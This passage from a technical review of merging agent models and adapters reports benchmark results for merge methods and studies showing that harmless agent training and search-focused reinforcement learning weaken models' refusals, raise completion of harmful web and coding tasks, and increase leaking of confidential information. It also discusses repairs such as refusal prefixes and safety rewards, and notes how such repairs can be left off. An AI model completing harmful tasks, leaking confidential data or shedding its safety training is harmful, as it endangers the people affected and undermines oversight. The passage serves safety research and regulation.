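| Base model | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 48.70 |
| Coding specialist | 40.7 | 52.3 | 55.0 | 49.35 |
| Tool specialist | 35.5 | 73.6 | 53.3 | 54.16 |
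| Memory specialist | 40.8 | 53.6 | 78.9 | 57.77 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 | 58.28 |
| TIES | 41.5 | 62.4 | 76.2 | 60.02 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 63.33 |
| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 64.82 |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 66.55 |

The coding specialist was slightly worse at calling tools than its base model. The merged model wrote code at least as well as the coding specialist and called tools about as well as the tool specialist. On one test, where a request needs several calls to different functions, the coding specialist scored 51.5% and the merged model 91.0%. Merging only the coding and tool agents gave the same result, with an average of 60.0 on the eight relevant tests, compared with 46.5 for the coding specialist and 54.6 for the tool specialist.

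The ease of the procedure matters as much as the scores for a rule about certified base models. All three parents were available for download, and RAM requires no training, training data or example tasks. Someone with a coding model that uses tools poorly can fix that by merging it with another group's published model.

The gap between RAM+'s 66.55 and the best specialist's 57.77 overstates the advantage of merging, because that specialist was tested outside its field two thirds of the time. A user who picked the right specialist for each domain would average 64.4, only about two points below RAM+. In a wider set of tests that Yuan and colleagues also ran, each specialist beat RAM+ in its own field, by 50.9 to 49.0 in coding, 77.7 to 77.5 in tool use and 78.4 to 77.6 in memory. The single merged model therefore performs about as well as the three specialists do in their own fields, and the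 claim that it surpasses them depends on the choice of tests.

Some of the tests are also small. RAM+ had its largest lead over the tool specialist, 70.8% to 58.3%, on a test where every score is a multiple of 1/24. That suggests the test has 24 tasks, so RAM+ would have led by three.

The scores by domain are consistent with dilution causing the losses. Compared with the specialist in each field, task arithmetic lost 12 points in tool use and 8 in memory, where the specialists had made many changes that the other agents had not. It lost nothing in coding, where 94% of the specialist's changes were shared with other agents. DARE's strong results are harder to explain, since Yuan and colleagues argue that dropping changes at random should damage agents that made few of them. One possible reason is that if DARE drops two thirds of the changes and triples the rest, and averaging then divides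 by three, a third of the changes enter at full strength, whereas plain averaging would apply all of them at a third of their strength.

RAM should help less as the number of agents grows. When Yuan and colleagues added a web-search agent and an agent that reasons with tools, the share of the tool agent's changes that no other agent had made fell from 40.8% to 26.1%, and the memory agent's share fell from 47.5% to 21.9%. They also merged three agents built on Llama-3.2-3B, for search, mathematics and tool use. RAM again beat the other methods on the agents' own tasks, but the merged model's score for following general instructions fell by about 2 to 4 points, compared with up to 13 points with TIES.

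None of these tests requires the model to work as an agent for long. The tool-use tests compare the model's calls with the correct ones but never run them. The coding tests run a program once, and the memory tests check whether an answer contains the right words. A model could do well on all of them and still be unable to recover when a tool returns an error. Yuan and colleagues also report no test of whether the merged model still refuses harmful requests.

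### Agent-Role Merging

In *ARM*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) merged agents and tested them on multi-step tasks. The three parent models were versions of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned with supervised learning on simulated recordings of agents at work. One learned airline and retail customer service, another learned office tasks that span several applications, and the third learned to use an operating system and shop online.

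Their method, Agent-Role Merging (ARM), has three steps.

1. Merge the three agents with several standard methods, including plain averaging, task arithmetic and TIES, to get a set of candidates.
2. Pick the candidate whose internal activity most resembles that of the specialists.
3. Copy small pieces of a specialist into the chosen candidate wherever the candidate is still weak.

For the second step, Feng and colleagues ran each model on recorded tasks and measured the activity of the neurons in its feed-forward layers. They looked only at the parts of each recording where an error would be costly, such as a tool call or a final answer that must be valid JSON. In each layer, they took the neurons with the highest activity as the important ones for that kind of task. If S is the set of important neurons in the specialist and S′ the set in the candidate, the overlap score is

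$$\frac{|S\cap S'|}{|S\cup S'|}$$

If each set has 100 neurons and 60 neurons are in both, the score is 60/140, or 0.43. Feng and colleagues average the score over the task types and choose the candidate with the highest mean score. For Qwen3-8B, that candidate was the plain average of the three agents.

The third step tests the chosen candidate on separate development tasks to find its weak spots. For each weak task type, it copies the specialist's important neurons into the merged model, along with all their input and output weights. It skips any neuron that the merged model uses for another type of task. For customer service, office work and shopping, this meant copying roughly 2% to 3% of the neurons.

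The table shows percentage scores on six sets of tasks: customer service (Tau-bench), online shopping (WebShop), an operating system (OS), office applications (OfficeBench), databases (DB-bench) and household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld). None of the parent models were trained on DB-bench or ALFWorld.

| Model | WebShop | OS | Tau-bench | OfficeBench | DB-bench | ALFWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
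| Base model | 30.5 | 13.2 | 32.0 | 2.9 | 41.3 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Best specialist for each task set | 64.8 | 29.2 | 43.8 | 37.5 | 45.7 | 44.0 | 44.2 |
| Plain average | 63.8 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 49.8 | 44.7 | 46.0 | 41.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 61.8 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 15.5 | 38.3 | 10.0 | 29.3 |
| TIES | 50.6 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 32.0 | 36.2 |
| ARM | 62.9 | 35.4 | 28.5 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 44.6 |

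ARM averages 44.6, and choosing the best specialist for each task set averages 44.2. This difference is too small to mean much, since ALFWorld, for example, has only 50 tasks. But a user of the merged model needs one file instead of three and does not have to know which specialist suits a request.

The merged model did much worse than the specialist in customer service, which the average does not show. It scored 28.5% on tau-bench, compared with 43.8% for the customer-service specialist and 32.0% for the untouched base model. The other two parents probably caused the loss, because their own training had already cut their tau-bench scores to about 16%. Copying neurons from the specialist recovered only part of the loss.

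Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with three specialists built on Qwen2.5-7B. ARM averaged 45.7, compared with 41.2 for choosing the best specialist on each task set. However, the base model beat every specialist on DB-bench and ALFWorld, and including it among the choices raises the 41.2 to 45.6. For both sets of agents, then, ARM performs about as well as choosing the best available model for each task set.

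### Why merged agents fail unpredictably

The simpler merging methods gave inconsistent results. With the Qwen3 agents, plain averaging scored 49.8% on OfficeBench, well above the office specialist's 37.5%. With the Qwen2.5 agents, trained by the same recipe, it scored 4.8%, far below their office specialist's 40.0%. TIES scored 43.3% with the Qwen3 agents and 2.9% with the Qwen2.5 agents. The parents' scores don't predict this difference, so an assessor who had tested every parent would still have to test the merged model.

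Agents are sensitive to merging because a small error early in a task can ruin the rest of it. OfficeBench rejects any action that is not in the required format. The best simple merge of the Qwen2.5 agents ended 9 of 106 office tasks with output that the test software could not read, for instance one command wrapped inside another. ARM reduced this to 5.

Feng and colleagues also describe a customer-service task in which a merged model got an error when it tried to change the passengers on a booking. The model then cancelled the reservation and repeatedly requested a new booking, although the payment never matched the price. ARM's version completed the task. On a test with single answers, the error would have counted as one mistake, but here the agent failed the whole task.

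Feng and colleagues call ARM training-free because it never computes a gradient, but it does need data. They used 1,240 recordings of agents working on 699 tasks. Making the recordings took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, and merging took less than 20 minutes. The recordings came from the same benchmarks as the test tasks, but covered different tasks or easier versions. Someone with three downloaded agents could do this with little computing time, but would first need examples of the work each agent is meant to do.

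### Pairs of agents that interfere

Whether a merge helps can also depend on which agents are merged. In *USA*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained separate agents for mathematics, science and code from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. Each agent could run code while solving a problem, and a larger teacher model corrected its attempts token by token. Zhong and colleagues then merged the agents in pairs and compared each merged model with the agent trained only on the subject being tested.

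| Merged pair | Tested on | Single agent | Plain average of the pair | After USA training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematics | mathematics | 35.5 | 39.0 | 41.5 |
| Code and mathematics | code | 30.3 | 33.0 | 35.6 |
| Mathematics and science | mathematics | 35.5 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Mathematics and science | science | 48.4 | 45.4 | 53.5 |

Merging the code and mathematics agents improved both skills, while merging the mathematics and science agents made both worse. Other merging methods, including TIES, DARE and one that tunes the merging weights layer by layer, also performed worse than the single agent on mathematics and science.

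To explain the difference, Zhong and colleagues measured how much two agents rely on the same weights. If two agents changed a weight by Δ₁ and Δ₂, their measure is

$$c=\frac{2\,|\Delta_1\Delta_2|}{\Delta_1^2+\Delta_2^2}$$

The measure is 0 when only one agent changed the weight and 1 when both changed it by the same amount. For example, changes of 0.030 and 0.010 give 0.6. The values clustered near 0 for the code and mathematics agents, but many were much higher for the mathematics and science agents. Yuan and colleagues instead blame the dilution of changes that only one agent made. Plain averaging also halved such changes in the code and mathematics agents, yet both skills improved.

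Zhong and colleagues' remedy, update-aware SAM (USA), changes how each agent is trained before merging. They train the agent briefly, record which weights move the most, and then train it to stay accurate even when those weights shift, because merging shifts those same weights. Merged agents trained this way beat the single agent on all six combinations tested, by 4.6 points on average. When the extra tolerance was assigned to weights at random, the merged model scored 47.9 on science instead of 53.5, so the choice of weights matters.

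The subjects themselves may also conflict. One agent trained on a mixture of mathematics and science data, without merging, scored 33.7 in mathematics and 47.0 in science, both below the agents trained on one subject. Developers can prepare agents for merging when they train the agents themselves, but not when they collect published ones.

### How often merges of public models help

In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and found 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random selections of these versions and measured average accuracy on 16 standard tests, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives their results for task arithmetic, averaged over the four base models.

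| Models merged | Share of merges that beat the base model | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.1 points |
| 2 | 49% | about 0 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.5 points |
| 6 | 100% | +0.7 points |
| 12 | 100% | +1.0 point |

So a merge of two random public models was as likely to do worse than the base model as to do better. Larger merges reliably beat the base model, but only by a little. This may be because averaging many models shrinks each one's quirks but keeps the improvements that several of them share. That also makes large merges a poor way to carry over a skill that only one parent has.

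More elaborate methods mostly did no better. TIES stayed within about a quarter of a point of the base model. Two methods that reshape the main directions of the weight differences got steadily worse as more models were merged, losing 2.4 and 5.4 points with 12 models. Hitit and colleagues suggest that these methods assume each parent has a distinct, well-defined skill, which random uploads do not have. The methods that lost the most also moved the merged weights furthest from the base model.

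The paper also claims that task arithmetic usually beats the best single fine-tuned model, but its reference scores cast doubt on this. For Qwen3-4B, it lists the best fine-tuned model at 54.5%, yet the same table shows that 75% of the individual models scored higher. The comparison with the base model does not have this problem.

None of the 16 tests involves tools or tasks with several steps, so they provide little evidence of how often merged agents fail. Averaging public models lowered scores on the knowledge tests by at most a few points, but in the agent experiments, plain averaging lowered the Qwen2.5 agents' OfficeBench score by 35 points.

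### Merging compared with joint training

A developer who has all the training data can train one model on everything instead of merging specialists. In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches for instruction-following, mathematics, other languages, coding and safety. They used eight base models with 2 to 9 billion weights and trained the specialists themselves, partly because the quality of public ones varied too much. Joint training scored higher in the specialists' own fields when the tasks were balanced and did not conflict. Merging often preserved general abilities better, and it worked better on stronger base models.

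Merging gave a similar result in commercial customer support. For *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) trained more than 200 models at the communications company Dialpad on tasks such as sorting requests, summarising calls and answering questions. Specialists merged with TIES never matched one model trained on all the tasks, and merging four specialists instead of three did not raise the average score.

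A simpler merge, averaging each specialist with its own base model, worked better. This halves the changes that training made to the specialist's weights. For models with at least 4 billion weights, averaging lowered scores on the specialist's own tasks by at most 2.6 points and raised scores on other tasks by 7 to 16 points. Before averaging, one specialist trained to label the outcome of a call scored below 5 out of 100 on every writing task. An averaged model can therefore keep most of a narrow skill and recover the general ability that specialist training had damaged, which may explain why some merged agents outperform the models they were made from.

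Joint training's advantage over merging matters less to an outsider, because joint training requires the data and computing power for every task, while merging needs only the finished weights. The people most likely to add agentic skill to someone else's certified model are also the least able to train jointly, so merging is relevant to a regulator even if it is clearly inferior.

### Merging an agent with a model that has never acted

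Most of these merges combined agents with other agents. A regulator might worry more about merging an agent with a medical, legal or other specialist model that has had no agent training. If the merge worked, the resulting model could act on its specialist knowledge, although neither parent's developer had built such a system.

None of the experiments above tests a medical or legal model in this way, but several come close. CURE, the coding specialist in the RAM experiment, was poor at calling tools, but merging it with ToolRL produced a model good at both coding and tool calling. One parent in the Llama experiment had been trained only on mathematics. At Dialpad, a specialist that had learned when to call a tool and when to ask the user a question was merged with others that had no tool training. It is unclear how much of the tool skill survived, because Laskar and colleagues scored the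 tool specialist's responses by word overlap with a reference answer and report only averages for the merged models. Tang and colleagues' skill vector also improved models that had been trained only on their tools' manuals.

Medical and legal models may be harder to merge than a coding model trained with reinforcement learning, because developers usually train them with supervised fine-tuning on large collections of text, which changes more of the weights. If training changed most of the same weights in both parents, RAM has few unshared changes to protect, and the interference that Zhong and colleagues measured becomes more likely. Reinforcement learning can change few weights. It changed only 3.2% of the coding agent's weights, and the agent kept its skill under every merging method in the table.

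A convincing test needs tasks that require both skills, such as reading a patient's record with tools and then choosing a treatment. The RAM and ARM experiments scored each skill separately, which can be misleading. For example, Ge's adapter-switching agent passed most tasks that needed one new skill but very few that needed both.

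## How agent training weakens a model's refusals

Most of the experiments so far measured what a model gained from an adapter or a merge. Few checked whether it still refused harmful requests, which developers usually train a model to do before they release it. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested this in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They trained chat models on recordings of harmless agent work and then gave them harmful tasks. Every model completed more of those tasks than before the training, and most refused fewer.

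### Harmless training data

Hahm and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make a web agent and a coding agent from each of three openly released models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The web agents learned from recordings of ordinary website navigation. The coding agents learned from CodeActInstruct, a set of examples in which a model solves problems by writing and running code. Hahm and colleagues also trained two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, as coding agents.

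They measured useful skill with 165 web tasks from WebArena-Lite and 124 household chores that the agent does by writing code in a text-based world. To measure safety on the web, they built WebDojo, a set of seven imitation websites, and gave the agent 63 harmful tasks there, such as buying illegal goods or posting abuse. For coding, they used 2,085 tasks from RedCode-Exec, which asks the agent to run dangerous code, such as code that deletes critical system files. An agent can complete a harmful task, refuse it, or try it and fail. The table shows percentages before and after training.

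| Model and kind of agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, coding | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, coding | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
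| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, coding | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, coding | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Agent training can raise the number of harmful tasks a model completes by weakening its refusals or by making it more skilled. On the web, only Llama refused less after training, declining 5 of the 63 tasks instead of 20. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often, yet GLM completed 34 harmful tasks instead of 17 and Qwen 36 instead of 9. They had rarely refused before, and training mainly gave them the skill to carry out tasks they had tried and failed. In coding, all five models refused less, although GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell only three points. Llama's coding agent is the clearest case of lost refusals because its score on ordinary tasks did not change, which makes greater skill an unlikely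 explanation.

The harness also contributes to the low refusal rates on the web, because it instructs the agent to try its best not to reject the user's demands. This instruction was the same before and after training, so it does not explain the drop in Llama's refusal rate, but the same models might refuse more under neutral instructions.

Hahm and colleagues do not say whether they trained adapters or used full fine-tuning. They list a learning rate, a batch size and a single pass through the data, but no adapter rank, which hints at full fine-tuning. Adapters can do similar damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B, though less than training on harmful data did.

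Agent training can also cause harm beyond weaker refusals. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a test that gives an agent a goal and an opportunity to leak confidential information. Llama 3.3 70B leaked in 4.6% of runs before training and in 15.5% after training on examples of harmless tool use. The same models showed no scheming in a separate set of tests, so the training did not make them behave worse in general.

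### Why refusals fade

Training on harmless agent recordings teaches a model to respond to a request by starting work on it. The training data contains no requests that the model should turn down, so the training never reinforces refusing.

Refusals are also easy to weaken because they depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. The original Llama model began all of its WebDojo refusals with "I cannot" and 86% of its RedCode-Exec refusals with "I can't". After training, it was much more likely to open a reply with the first tokens of an action, and a reply that starts this way usually continues with the action.

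To test this, Hahm and colleagues had the harness begin every reply of the trained Llama agent with "I can't". The web agent then refused all the harmful tasks, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. The coding agent refused only 11.1% of harmful tasks, up from 2.6%, and its success on household chores fell from 84.3% to 46.8%. (The paper gives 71.8% for the same agent's chores in its main results and does not explain the difference.) The opening words therefore affected refusals much more on the web than in coding.

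The trained models still seem to recognise harmful requests while reading them, but that signal is gone by the time they begin to answer. Hahm and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to give harmful text a positive score and harmless text a negative one. For the trained Llama web agent, the score averaged 6.14 over a whole harmful request but was −4.87 at the last token before the reply. The other two models showed the same pattern.

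*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a compatible explanation, that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that routes harmful requests to refusals. If so, refusals should be easy to lose and fairly easy to restore. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes other researchers' proposals that safety training affects only a small share of the weights, or that further training moves a model back towards its pre-training behavior. These explanations could all be partly right, and Hahm's experiments do not distinguish between them.

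### Reinforcement learning for search

Reinforcement learning can weaken refusals in a similar way, because a reward for correct answers gives the model no credit for refusing. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion weights to answer factual questions with a search tool. The reward depended on matching the right answer exactly and using the correct format.

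On plain harmful requests, the trained models looked as safe as the originals. Their refusal scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed by no more than about a point, staying at 92 for Qwen and 96 to 97 for Llama. But with web access, the trained Llama model sent harmful search queries in 57.1% of cases. In a simple stress test, the trained models' searches were up to 69.6% less safe than the originals', and the trained models often made several harmful searches in a row where an original model made one safe search and stopped.

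Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to the training reward. The original models had learned to turn a harmful question into a harmless search, for instance about the legal consequences of a crime. Queries that closely match the question are better at finding an exact answer, so training reinforced them. Over 200 training steps, accuracy rose while the safety of the searches under the stress test fell. The researchers ran each of their 16 configurations only once, but the effect appeared in both model families and at all four sizes.

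Agents may also fail to admit ignorance for the same reason. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes tests on questions that the available documents could not answer, in which the search tool returned a message to that effect. Search-R1, an agent whose reward gave no credit for answering "unknown", gave that answer in under 1% of attempts and a wrong answer in 94%. Three other models gave up 83.7% of the time on average. The reward cannot fully explain the failure, because two of Anthropic's commercial models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, also ignored the tool's message almost every time.

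In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the search tool from the effect of training. They counted harmful answers to three sets of requests. RRB and StrongREJECT contain mostly direct harmful requests, and WildTeaming contains harmful requests disguised with tricks such as role-play. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is another reinforcement learning algorithm, which uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B, with accuracy on TriviaQA's trivia questions in the last column.

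| Version of the model | Harmful on RRB | Harmful on StrongREJECT | Harmful on WildTeaming | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search tool | 16.2 | 14.3 | 81.7 | 39.2 |
| Search tool, no training | 29.1 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 45.5 |
| Search tool, PPO training | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 | 54.9 |
| Search tool, GRPO training | 23.0 | 20.0 | 78.8 | 54.7 |
| PPO with safety rewards | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 54.9 |
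| GRPO with safety rewards | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 53.7 |

The search tool raised the model's harmful rate on StrongREJECT by 13 points without any change to its weights, and PPO training raised it by another 9. Testing the released model only as a chatbot would have missed both increases. The tool had less effect on a larger Qwen model with 14 billion weights, whose harmful rate was 8.8% without the tool and 7.9% with it.

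Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO training lowered the harmful rate compared with the untrained agent, whereas Yang and colleagues found that GRPO did more damage than PPO. Zhan and colleagues used a stronger penalty on drifting away from the starting model and added a second stabilising term, which may have protected the model's refusals. They also did not apply Yang's stress test. So reinforcement learning for search does not always make a model less safe, and the training recipe appears to matter as much as the choice to train.

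### Whether a smaller adapter does less damage

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained adapters of different ranks for Gemma3-4B, a model that reads both images and text. They used about 1,500 examples of racially stereotyped answers to questions about photographs of faces. Another AI model then rated the adapted models' answers to unrelated questions from 0 (harmless) to 100 (severely misaligned).

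On questions with images, the score was 1.4 before training, 39.1 with a rank-8 adapter, 70.7 at rank 128 and 71.4 at rank 256. On text-only questions, the rank-8 adapter scored 1.2, close to the original model, and the rank-128 adapter scored 41.2. A text-only test would therefore have missed the rank-8 adapter's effect on how the model answered questions with images.

These results are weak evidence about harmless agent training, because the data were deliberately harmful and the tests, despite the paper's title, involved answering questions rather than using tools. Gulati and Raval kept the worst of three answers to each question, although they report the same trend for the average. They also used one learning rate at every rank, so part of the difference may come from how well that rate suited each adapter. The paper gives the same score, 39.12 ± 1.51, for the rank-8 adapter and for a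 different experiment in which only 10% of the training data was harmful, so one of the scores may be a copying error.

The evidence on harmless training data comes from image generators. *SPQR* (2025) compares adapters of ranks 4, 8 and 16 and reports that higher ranks weakened safety more, and that adapters often preserved safety at least as well as fuller forms of training. This is consistent with a small adapter having less capacity to change behaviour that its training data don't cover. But *RefusalGuard* still found that ordinary adapters substantially damaged safety in language models. Nobody has yet trained agents on the same harmless recordings at several ranks and counted their refusals, so regulators have no basis for treating adapters below some rank as safe.

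### What merging does to refusals

Merging can carry refusals over, weaken them or make them too broad. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, one to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, and the other to grade medical requests on a four-point scale of harm. They merged the two with equal weight, using four standard methods.

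| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harm graded correctly | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.7% | 0.3% | 92.9% |
| Refusal specialist | 88.0% | 0.8% | 73.8% |
| Grading specialist | 0.8% | 77.0% | 100.0% |
| Plain average | 81.1% | 12.7% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 82.2% | 0.6% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 85.3% | 0.8% | 72.9% |

The fourth method, which interpolates along a curve, gave almost the same result as the plain average. Refusals survived every merge, while the ability to grade harm nearly vanished. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the refusal specialist's larger training set and weight difference. It had trained on about 262,000 examples, compared with about 9,000 for the grading specialist, and its weight difference was four to five times larger in every layer. When they retrained the refusal specialist on 9,000 examples, it refused 77.0%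 of harmful requests on its own, and the merged models refused between 29.2% and 69.2%.

The two weight differences were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, but combining them caused enough interference to destroy a skill. Tang and colleagues had argued that near-perpendicular differences can be combined without interfering.

For agents, the same reasoning suggests that a merged model's refusals depend on which parent changed the weights more. If agent training weakened one parent's refusals, averaging it with two models whose refusals are intact would cut the damage to a third. Yuan and colleagues' RAM method, which applies a change in full when only one agent made it, could keep the full damage along with the skill. Neither outcome is certain, because nobody has measured refusals in such merged agents. Earlier work cited by Choudhary and colleagues found that merging one misaligned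 model with aligned ones can compromise the merged model.

Merging a model with its pre-trained version can also weaken its safety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that safety scores on a test of toxic language fell as the share of pre-trained weights rose, then levelled off near the pre-trained model's score. The paper argues that this adds no new risk, since anyone can already download the pre-trained model. That argument holds for a chatbot, but a merged model that keeps most of an agent's skill and loses some of its refusals is more useful for causing harm than a pre-trained model that cannot act.

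Cruder merges can make models partly answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models that begin to refuse and then give part of the harmful answer anyway, and others that decline to discuss basic medical triage. Average scores can hide such failures. In MergeBench, He and colleagues average safety with four other skills, so a merged model could lose many of its refusals and still rank well. Song and Zheng add that a merged model's safety may vary with the ability it is using, so assessors would need to test refusals separately for each kind of task.

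### Repairs and their costs

Hahm and colleagues' own fix, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), replaces "I can't" with a sentence that prompts the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. GPT-4o writes five candidate sentences in each round. Each candidate is tested as the opening of the agent's reply, and its score is the share of harmful tasks the agent refuses plus the share of harmless tasks it does not refuse. GPT-4o gets the highest-scoring sentences as examples for the next round. After 20 rounds, the highest-scoring sentence becomes the fixed opening of every reply. In a typical winning sentence, the agent promises to help with constructive tasks and refuse harmful ones.

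On the web, PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by 68.3 points on average and cost 1.8 points of success on ordinary tasks. The trained Llama agent then refused 79.4% of harmful web tasks and completed 9.5%. In coding, the average gain was 44.6 points for the same average cost, but the models differed widely:

| Coding agent | Harmful tasks refused, without → with PING | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with PING |
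|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 → 35.6 | 71.8 → 68.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.5 → 63.5 | 72.6 → 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1 → 29.9 | 85.5 → 82.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.0 → 73.0 | 70.2 → 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2 → 69.5 | 83.9 → 79.0 |

Even with PING, the Llama and Qwen agents failed to refuse about two thirds of the dangerous coding tasks. Hahm and colleagues chose PING's sentences for web tasks using only seven harmful and seven harmless tasks, from the same benchmark as the safety test, so the sentences may work less well on unfamiliar websites. They also tested separate guard models, which block requests that look harmful. One, WildGuard, blocked 12.2% of the Llama agent's dangerous tasks and 32.6% of the Qwen agent's, slightly more than the Qwen agent refused with PING. Combining PING with a guard model usually worked best.

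Developers who train the agent themselves can include safety in the reward. Zhan and colleagues mixed about 12,000 harmful requests into 79,000 ordinary questions and rewarded answers to the harmful ones for being both safe and helpful. They also scored each search query as part of the reward. Harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B almost disappeared, while its accuracy on TriviaQA did not change under PPO and fell by one point under GRPO. The method worked less well on a model with 3 billion weights, which still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the trick requests. The same AI model appears to have judged safety in both training and testing, so the results may somewhat overstate the improvement. Blocking unsafe searches without retraining cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate on StrongREJECT only from 36.3% to 31.1%.

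Yang and colleagues used only harmless questions in the reinforcement learning itself. Before it began, they used 600 harmful requests to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful search queries from harmless ones. During training, they subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a query leaned towards the harmful side:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\max(0,\; h\cdot d)$$

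Here h is the model's internal state as it starts a search, d is the harmful direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A few ordinary questions produce states that lean slightly towards d, and these were enough to train on. The penalty restored the original level of search safety with little loss of accuracy and 0.3% more computation per step. Penalising a random direction had no effect. The method has not been tested against requests designed to get around it.

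Supervised safety training can reduce an agent's skill far more. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) examines Qwen3-4B after training with AgentAlign, a published set of examples for making agents refuse harmful tasks. The model's score fell from 64% to 17% on a test of tool calls over several turns, and from 86% to 65% on another tool test, because it had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls. AgentAlign's developers had reported very little loss, but they measured it on easier harmless tasks. A developer who needs a working agent has a strong reason to skip safety training that reduces its skill this much.

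Training refusals through an adapter may do less harm to a model's other abilities. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) suggests that full fine-tuning on refusals harms reasoning because it changes the weights in many unnecessary directions, which a low-rank adapter cannot do. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) uses such an adapter as a safety patch and reports a negligible loss of general performance. Neither paper tested its adapter on an agent.

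Adding a weight difference taken from a model that refuses well can also restore refusals in a model that has lost them. Too large a difference can badly damage the model's skill, as Choudhary and colleagues' merges suggest. Their grading specialist refused almost nothing, and averaging it with the refusal specialist raised its refusal rate to 81.1% but cut its grading accuracy from 77.0% to 12.7%. *SafeMERGE* (2025) proposes merging only selected layers, which should preserve more of the skill.

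Developers can also constrain an adapter during training. *RefusalGuard* describes a method that protects the internal structure behind refusals, and reports that it preserved safety much better than ordinary LoRA when training on GSM8K math problems, with competitive accuracy. This shows that a model can learn mathematics without losing its refusals, but refusals may be harder to preserve when training for tool use, because an agent learns to act on almost every request.

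### Repairs that users can leave off

Many of these repairs are separate from the model. A PING sentence is part of the harness, so it is lost when someone runs the same weights with different software. A safety patch is a separate adapter file, and an agent adapter works without it. Merging the patch into a checkpoint protects only the people who choose that checkpoint. The constrained adapter and the safer rewards are harder to remove because they put the refusals and the skill in the same weights, but whoever trains the agent has to choose to use them.

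A certificate of how often a base model refused harmful requests at release is therefore weak evidence of how often the agents other people later build from it will refuse them. Hahm's training recordings were harmless, and whoever publishes an agent trained on such data may not know that its refusals have weakened. People can also deliberately train adapters to make a model less safe, which is one reason for hosts to screen what they run.

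## Predicting what an adapter does from its weights

A host that stores hundreds of thousands of adapters cannot easily load each one and test it as an agent. Inspecting the files would take much less computing. Researchers have trained software that can predict from an adapter's weights what sort of data it was trained on, how well it will score on a familiar test, and whether it contains certain hidden triggers. But no published study has predicted from the weights whether an adapter will make a model better at using tools. The closest attempt got better results by running the adapter than by inspecting its weights.

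### One change, many pairs of matrices

In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict an adapter's properties without running the base model or seeing the training data. People often share adapters with incomplete descriptions, so the weights may be the only reliable information about them.

The difficulty is that two files with very different numbers can contain the same adapter, because only the product of its matrices B and A affects the model. Take

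$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&t\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}2&-t\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad BA=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

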